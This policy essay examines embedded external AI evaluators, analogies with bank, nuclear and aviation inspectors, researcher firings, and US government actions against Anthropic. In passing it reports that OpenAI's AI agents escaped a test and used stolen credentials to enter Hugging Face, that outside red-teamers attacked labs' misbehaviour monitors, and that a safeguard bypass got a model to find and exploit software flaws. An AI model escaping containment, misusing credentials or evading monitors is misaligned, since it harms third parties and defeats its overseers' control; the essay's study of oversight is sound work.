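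This is still much better than silence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential to the deal. That right gives OpenAI more reason to avoid redactions and refusals, because each one may appear in the report.

OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and ask for a delay before publication. METR refuses payment here too, but it is less clear who pays for the other three assessments. Apollo offers a monitoring product and Goodfire a software platform, so both may have a commercial interest in good relations with developers. The pilots with known dates end within months, and OpenAI doesn't have to renew them. As at Anthropic, no government seems entitled to the full findings.

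Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the deal falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right. OpenAI told reporters that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the six-week pilot an "initial exercise," so the next round of agreements will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions.

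### What access has revealed so far

Shorter visits had already shown that outsiders working inside a company can find problems its staff have missed. In separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to catch their own models misbehaving. The nonprofit Redwood Research helped with the OpenAI exercise. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, which they couldn't have done if they had received only the finished models.

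A larger METR project at Anthropic shows how much a company can still keep from the public. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But METR also thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, and that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

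METR was evidently willing to contradict a company it relies on for access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a road map and so increase the danger.

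McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and an outsider can't tell how much of each redaction was for safety. The project was separate from the embedded team's work, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The embedded team's narrower rules should help. But if they let Anthropic redact information that could speed up a rival, future reports on this subject may have much the same gaps. Anthropic could let a government body with suitable security check the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions.

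Embedding also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that works at several companies holds confidential information from each of them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work from other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects.

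### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, a few weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. In July OpenAI revealed that the agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI then let METR's team work in its offices for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August.

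Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

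OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not publicly explain what else they had done.

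Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is true. Companies have to protect secrets, and employment law and privacy may limit what OpenAI can say. But the effect on colleagues is much the same either way. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and the safest course is to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls clear rules a key early test of whether the company can repair the damage. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

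The November agreements make the rules clearer for employees on the approved list, who know they may speak to the assessors. But the agreements could make things worse for everyone else. Someone who isn't on the list and has noticed a problem can't discuss it in confidence, because the assessors must tell OpenAI before the conversation goes any further. A company could use those notices to identify its internal critics.

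OpenAI could fix this by promising in writing not to punish employees for telling an embedded assessor anything relevant to safety, and by letting any employee request a private interview. The assessors are already inside the building and bound to secrecy, so talking to them is much less risky than leaking. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make the promise easier to enforce.

### The bank examiners' example

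Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work inside it to notice dangerous bets before the public has to pay for them.

Government examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. They read internal risk reports, attend meetings, test samples of loans and interview managers. The law entitles them to see the bank's records and question its officers. When they find a weakness, they tell the board to fix it by a certain date, and they rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). If the bank doesn't respond, their agency can restrict its business, fine it or remove its executives.

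METR has none of these powers and far fewer people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase. They still failed to prevent a trading loss of about $6 billion in the bank's London office that year. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. This is a fair warning about how much they can cover, but METR's work on acceleration suggests that a few experts can still learn a great deal by studying one well-chosen question.

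METR is more open than bank examiners, whose ratings and reports are confidential, so depositors can't find out that examiners have been criticizing a bank for years. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough.

Supervisors may be reluctant to use their legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One employee said of the teams based in banks, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture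 set in." Employees were also afraid to contradict their bosses, who liked consensus. Some thought they had to be agreeable to get information from a bank, even though the law already entitled them to it.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in 2011 as part of the hiring that followed, examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She alleged that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her after seven months because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it based personnel decisions on performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial of the facts.

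Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In them, a senior supervisor privately calls a Goldman deal "legal but shady," but the team raises its concerns with the bank only gently. The recordings closely fit Beim's description of the culture, though they don't prove why she lost her job.

Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's staff as colleagues is good for access, but the closeness it creates is also slightly worrying. Cultural capture may be a greater risk in AI than in banking because evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool. Politics can also weaken examiners. Hill (2026), in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, reports that recent federal policies made it harder for examiners to criticize banks, and that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat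 wants regulators to scrap those policies.

### Does a change of examiner make a difference?

The best evidence comes from American banks with state charters. State and federal regulators take turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two rate the same bank a year or so apart. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal regulators downgraded banks about twice as often as state regulators did. States whose regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures.

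The researchers attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their more limited resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banks. In a separate study, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then valued people who understood the rules.

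A long ban on later employment may therefore do less good than people expect, and it could drive away scarce experts. A short ban still seems sensible for an evaluator who might otherwise negotiate a job while writing a report. In the United States, senior bank examiners must wait one year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined.

The result also suggests that it helps to alternate between organizations as well as people. A new METR employee would have the same managers, methods and need for access as the last one. If Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute repeated METR's assessment every second year, a consistent difference between their findings would reveal something about the evaluators. Individual examiners matter too. *Noisy Experts?*, by Agarwal, Seru and two other economists, found that who examined a bank partly predicted its rating, even after allowing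 for the bank's finances.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require a plant's operator to give resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees," which is close to Anthropic's phrase. The operator must also provide free office space, and it can't warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to.

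Inspectors walk through the plant, watch maintenance and check records, and report to a regional office of the commission. The commission publishes most of its inspection reports and can shut a plant down. It has normally limited inspectors to seven years at one site, so they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. The industry's fees cover most of the commission's budget, but a plant can't cut an inspector's pay or choose a different inspector.

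Even this system has failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel to contain the pressure. The resident inspectors had not recognized the damage. A few months earlier, the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced that decision. The inspectors' access and independence did little good because the inspectors were not focused on the right part of the plant and their superiors did not act in time.

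### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers do some of its certification work, because it can't afford enough engineers to check every part. Until the 2000s, the FAA generally chose these employees, and they reported directly to its engineers. Under a later system, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act for the FAA, while the FAA office supervising Boeing had fewer than 50 staff.

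Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led software called MCAS to push their noses down. A House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects for this role and banned managers from interfering with their work.

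Embedded evaluators are more independent than Boeing's employees, because they work for other organizations and can publish. But OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor. If officials accept these assessments as the check on OpenAI, the company will have chosen the government's inspectors, much as Boeing did.

### Which safeguards the AI arrangements have

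| Feature | Bank examiners | Nuclear inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | About five years for the heads of large-bank teams | Seven-year limit | None known | Short pilots, but no duty to bring in a successor |
| Legal power to demand evidence or changes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Line of report outside the company | To a regulator | To a regulator | To METR | To each assessor's own managers |
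| Limits on later employment | One year for senior examiners | General federal ethics rules | Unclear | "Cool off" periods |
| Public findings | Rarely | Usually | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include the cool-off periods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a process for resolving disputes.

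A law could add the missing powers without replacing the evaluators. It could require that a government body receive each report, unredacted, on the same day as the company. Developers would need that body's consent to expel an evaluator before a fixed term ends, and the body would have to publish its reasons for agreeing. Officials could abuse these powers too, for example to demand trade secrets, so a developer should be able to challenge their decisions in court.

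## What limits a government's power over AI developers?

In March 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and in June, in a separate dispute, it imposed export controls that took the company's two newest models off the market. Congress wrote the laws behind both actions to address other dangers, such as sabotage and technology reaching hostile armies. A developer in this position can negotiate, sue or ask Congress for a better law, and Anthropic has tried all three.

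### How an export rule shut down two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was meant for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend software.

On June 12, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before it could give any "foreign person" access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

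Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The order was also a poor fit for the apparent danger, because officials seem to have worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

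The order reportedly came after another American company complained to senior officials, according to lawyers at Mayer Brown writing on Mondaq. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business but also builds its own models. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them.

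A company that finds a dangerous weakness in a competitor's product should report it. But officials need a neutral party to check the report before they act, because the company reporting it may gain from the result. CAISI could have done this. It tested the safeguards later, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic says the bypass was minor. It says weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the order withheld nothing that foreign hackers couldn't get elsewhere. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, but the government has not published its own assessment.

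The official account focuses more on Anthropic's behavior. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports a senior official's claim that the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. It would be reasonable to restrict a model whose developer refused to fix a serious flaw. But the public doesn't know what officials asked Anthropic to do before June 12, or how it replied, so it is hard to tell whether the company was reckless or just disagreed with officials.

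Anthropic also says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. If that is right, the company cooperated with voluntary testing and still received no written explanation when officials changed their minds.

### Why lawyers called the order novel

Lutnick used what exporters call an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for a particular transaction or product. The department had sent such letters about computer chips, but The Indian Express (2026) describes this as the first major use of export-control law directly against AI models. Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

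- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's own regulations let it require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted that these powers extended that far. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify the item for which Fable 5 was necessary.

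It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not a copy of the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and this advice was still on its website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators think the department doesn't already have that power.

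The last problem was the order's geographic scope. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including civilians in allied countries. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they say a worldwide license requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

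A court could have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. But the government withdrew the order within weeks, which gives a judge a reason to dismiss the case without deciding whether the order was legal. The export-control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Courts are therefore a weak limit on a short export order, even one with a doubtful legal basis.

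### What Anthropic gave up to end the controls

Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed off the market. This makes some sense if officials trusted the chosen organizations, but it also meant that the government was deciding which companies could use the models, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) observe in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.

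On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this but not ordered it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the idea of the government picking the customers, but the company had an obvious reason to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models." Anthropic's announcement includes giving the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. It also describes a new filter that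 blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though the filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The filter dealt with the stated problem, but the promises about future models went much further. Under the voluntary testing order of June 2, officials could only ask for early access. Ten days later, they had an emergency power to use in bargaining with a company that was losing sales every day and preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce." No legislature voted for the promises, and they don't bind Anthropic's competitors. They may still be good policy, and Anthropic says it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

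On the public evidence, the June order was probably overreach. Its legal basis was thin, and a worldwide shutdown seems out of proportion to the flaw Anthropic describes. The evidence that officials wanted to punish the company is weaker, although the two sides were already in court over the earlier dispute.

### How a contract dispute became a ban

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

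That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days on February 24, 2026, to accept the new terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the government to use and too important for it to do without.

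Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his post would have barred a bakery that supplied an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

The formal decision came on March 3 and rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

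### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because the department had designated it under two laws with different routes to court (Mayer Brown, 2026). One case went to a federal trial court in California and the other directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
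| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates it | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to two of three judges |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Judge struck down the designation on August 27 | Court upheld the designation on September 25 |

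In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under section 3252, which Congress passed to protect military systems from hostile sabotage. The government dropped its argument that Anthropic had a backdoor into Claude and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

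In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation therefore stayed in force for more than six months before the court ruled on it.

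In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's reason for doing it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

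Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

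The majority's reading has some support. "Any person" is a broad phrase, and a model that refuses an order during an operation could get soldiers killed, whatever its developer's motives. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, officials can choose which developers to exclude, and a company that has annoyed them will be more likely to be excluded than another with the same restrictions.

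### Did officials punish Anthropic for speaking?

The different wording of the two laws explains why the judges disagreed about supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about retaliation, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, and that the action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without that speech.

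Lin found strong evidence of a punitive motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and sanctimonious rhetoric. In his memo, Michael attributed the rise in the company's risk level partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The department had worked with the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public.

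The government's best reply was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused their terms. The government argued that officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government admitted it would have worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed.

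The appeals court was more willing to trust the department's explanation. The majority thought the department had "ample support" for fearing that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing work the department considered necessary and authorized. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to update the model and on past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

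The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin ruled on Trump's and Hegseth's posts as well as a formal designation, and the posts were angrier and much broader than anything in the Washington case. That explains part of the disagreement, but Lin's conclusion on motive seems better supported, because officials put their complaints about the company's public statements in the memo justifying the decision.

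On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling could reach "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

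Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in department work. Contractors can still use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can buy it. Lin's permanent injunction remains in place, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The lawsuits have removed the broadest penalties but not the exclusion from Pentagon work, which matters most to a defense supplier.

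### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon had a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a weapons program's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier could attach its own moral rules to its products, commanders would have to remember which operations each supplier allowed. Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits, but no general would want to wait for an answer during an attack.

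Anthropic argued for the freedom to choose its contract terms and explain them in public. A company may know better than its customer what its product can't do safely, and the public has an interest in hearing about those limits. If officials can cripple a business for refusing a contract term, other suppliers will accept terms they think are dangerous and keep quiet about them. Trade associations told the court that their members now feared similar treatment.

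These principles conflict less than they seem to in this dispute. Elected officials can decide how the military uses AI by buying it from a company that accepts their terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier it liked. The department could also reasonably ask a contractor not to build Claude into a military system. But threatening a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic does not help give commanders reliable software.

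The principles would conflict more sharply if the military needed a model that only one company could supply, because refusing would then give that company real power over national defense. There were already signs of such dependence in 2026. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April, a few weeks after Hegseth had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. The government's need for Anthropic's technology may have restrained it about as much as the law did. A smaller developer whose products the government can easily replace would have less of this protection.

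### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act, which would also create licensed private verifiers, includes such a process, and a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes how it would work.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too close. A provisional order would expire after 45 days.

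A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met or the danger had passed.

The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in a federal trial court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive every order and a report every six months on the use of the power. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

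The Act both grants and limits government power. An export order restricts foreigners' access to a model, whereas the secretary could use the Act to stop Americans from training a model or using it inside the company that built it. That power would matter if a model broke out of a test before its developer had decided whether to release it.

### What would have been different in June

| | June 2026 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
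|---|---|---|
| Reason given to the company | None in the letter | Written basis for the order |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | 45 days at first |
| How to get it lifted | Private negotiation | Conditions stated in the order |
| Burden of justification | Anthropic had to apply for a license | Secretary had to justify the order at a hearing |
| Notice to Congress | No known requirement | Copy of every order |

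The most important difference would have been the Act's threshold, which counts help with a cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available." If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could do the same things as Fable 5, the secretary could not have used the reported bypass to justify the order. If officials had better evidence that the bypass exposed Mythos-level abilities, they would have had to put it in writing, and Anthropic could have tested the claim straight away.

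The secretary could also have written a better-targeted order that required Anthropic to block the bypass for all users but left the rest of Fable 5 running. The order could have included a condition for lifting it, such as a new filter stopping the technique in 99% of CAISI's attempts. Officials would then have had little excuse to hold out for promises about future models.

The time limits would have made no difference to the June controls, which lasted 18 days, well under the 45 allowed for a provisional order. A provisional order issued on June 12 could have run until July 27, and a final order could have followed it until late October. The secretary could therefore have kept Fable 5 off the market for 135 days before having to make a new finding.

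The hearing and court review might not have finished within 18 days either. They would have helped earlier, because officials deciding whether to act would have known that they might soon have to defend their evidence. Legion LegalTech might have gained nothing, because the Act gives the developer, not its customers, the right to a hearing.

### What the Act would leave untouched

Under the Act, any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. This would help, but an official could avoid this procedure by giving a different reason. In June, Lutnick cited the danger that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could impose export controls for the same stated reason, and Anthropic would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk. Congress could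 close much of this gap by requiring the same written reasons, time limits and hearing for any export order aimed at a single developer's model.

The supply-chain designation would also fall outside the Act, because the Pentagon never said that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. The Act would not stop a president from telling agencies to drop a supplier, or an official from threatening to use the Defense Production Act. Officials could still make informal requests, too. When OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, there was no order for a judge or Congress to examine.

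Requirements for written findings can also be hard to enforce. Before Hegseth could use section 3252, he had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain the decision to Congress. He declared that none were, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered. In the other case, the majority made hearings a weaker protection by excusing the department's procedural shortcuts on the ground that a proper process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

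The FRONTIER Act improves on this by placing the burden of justification on the commerce secretary. But appeals would go to the same court that upheld the Pentagon's designation, and it might defer to the secretary as well. Congress could say explicitly that an order lapses if officials skip a required step, unless the emergency left no time for it. It could also require a technical assessment from CAISI within a week, so that judges could compare it with the secretary's finding.

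The secretary could also misuse the power by doing nothing. Even if a private verifier reported an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. A secretary who was close to the developer, or worried about upsetting the stock market, could let the model stay on sale. The bill's limits protect companies from hasty orders much better than they protect the public when the secretary fails to issue a needed one. A modest fix would be to require the secretary to send Congress written reasons for refusing a verifier's request.

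## How can legislatures, employees and the public check these arrangements?

Outsiders can correct a mistake by a developer or an official only if they find out about it. They might learn of it from a report a company is legally required to publish, from an employee, or from someone with the power to inspect an agency's files. Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents, so the main American disclosure rules come from the states.

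### What developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every such developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It must send the office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

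California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March brought most of it into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

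| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Broad power for the agency to write further rules | No | Yes |
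| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |
| First state summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to evade. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover." A company might therefore argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. In New York, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough to suspect an incident.

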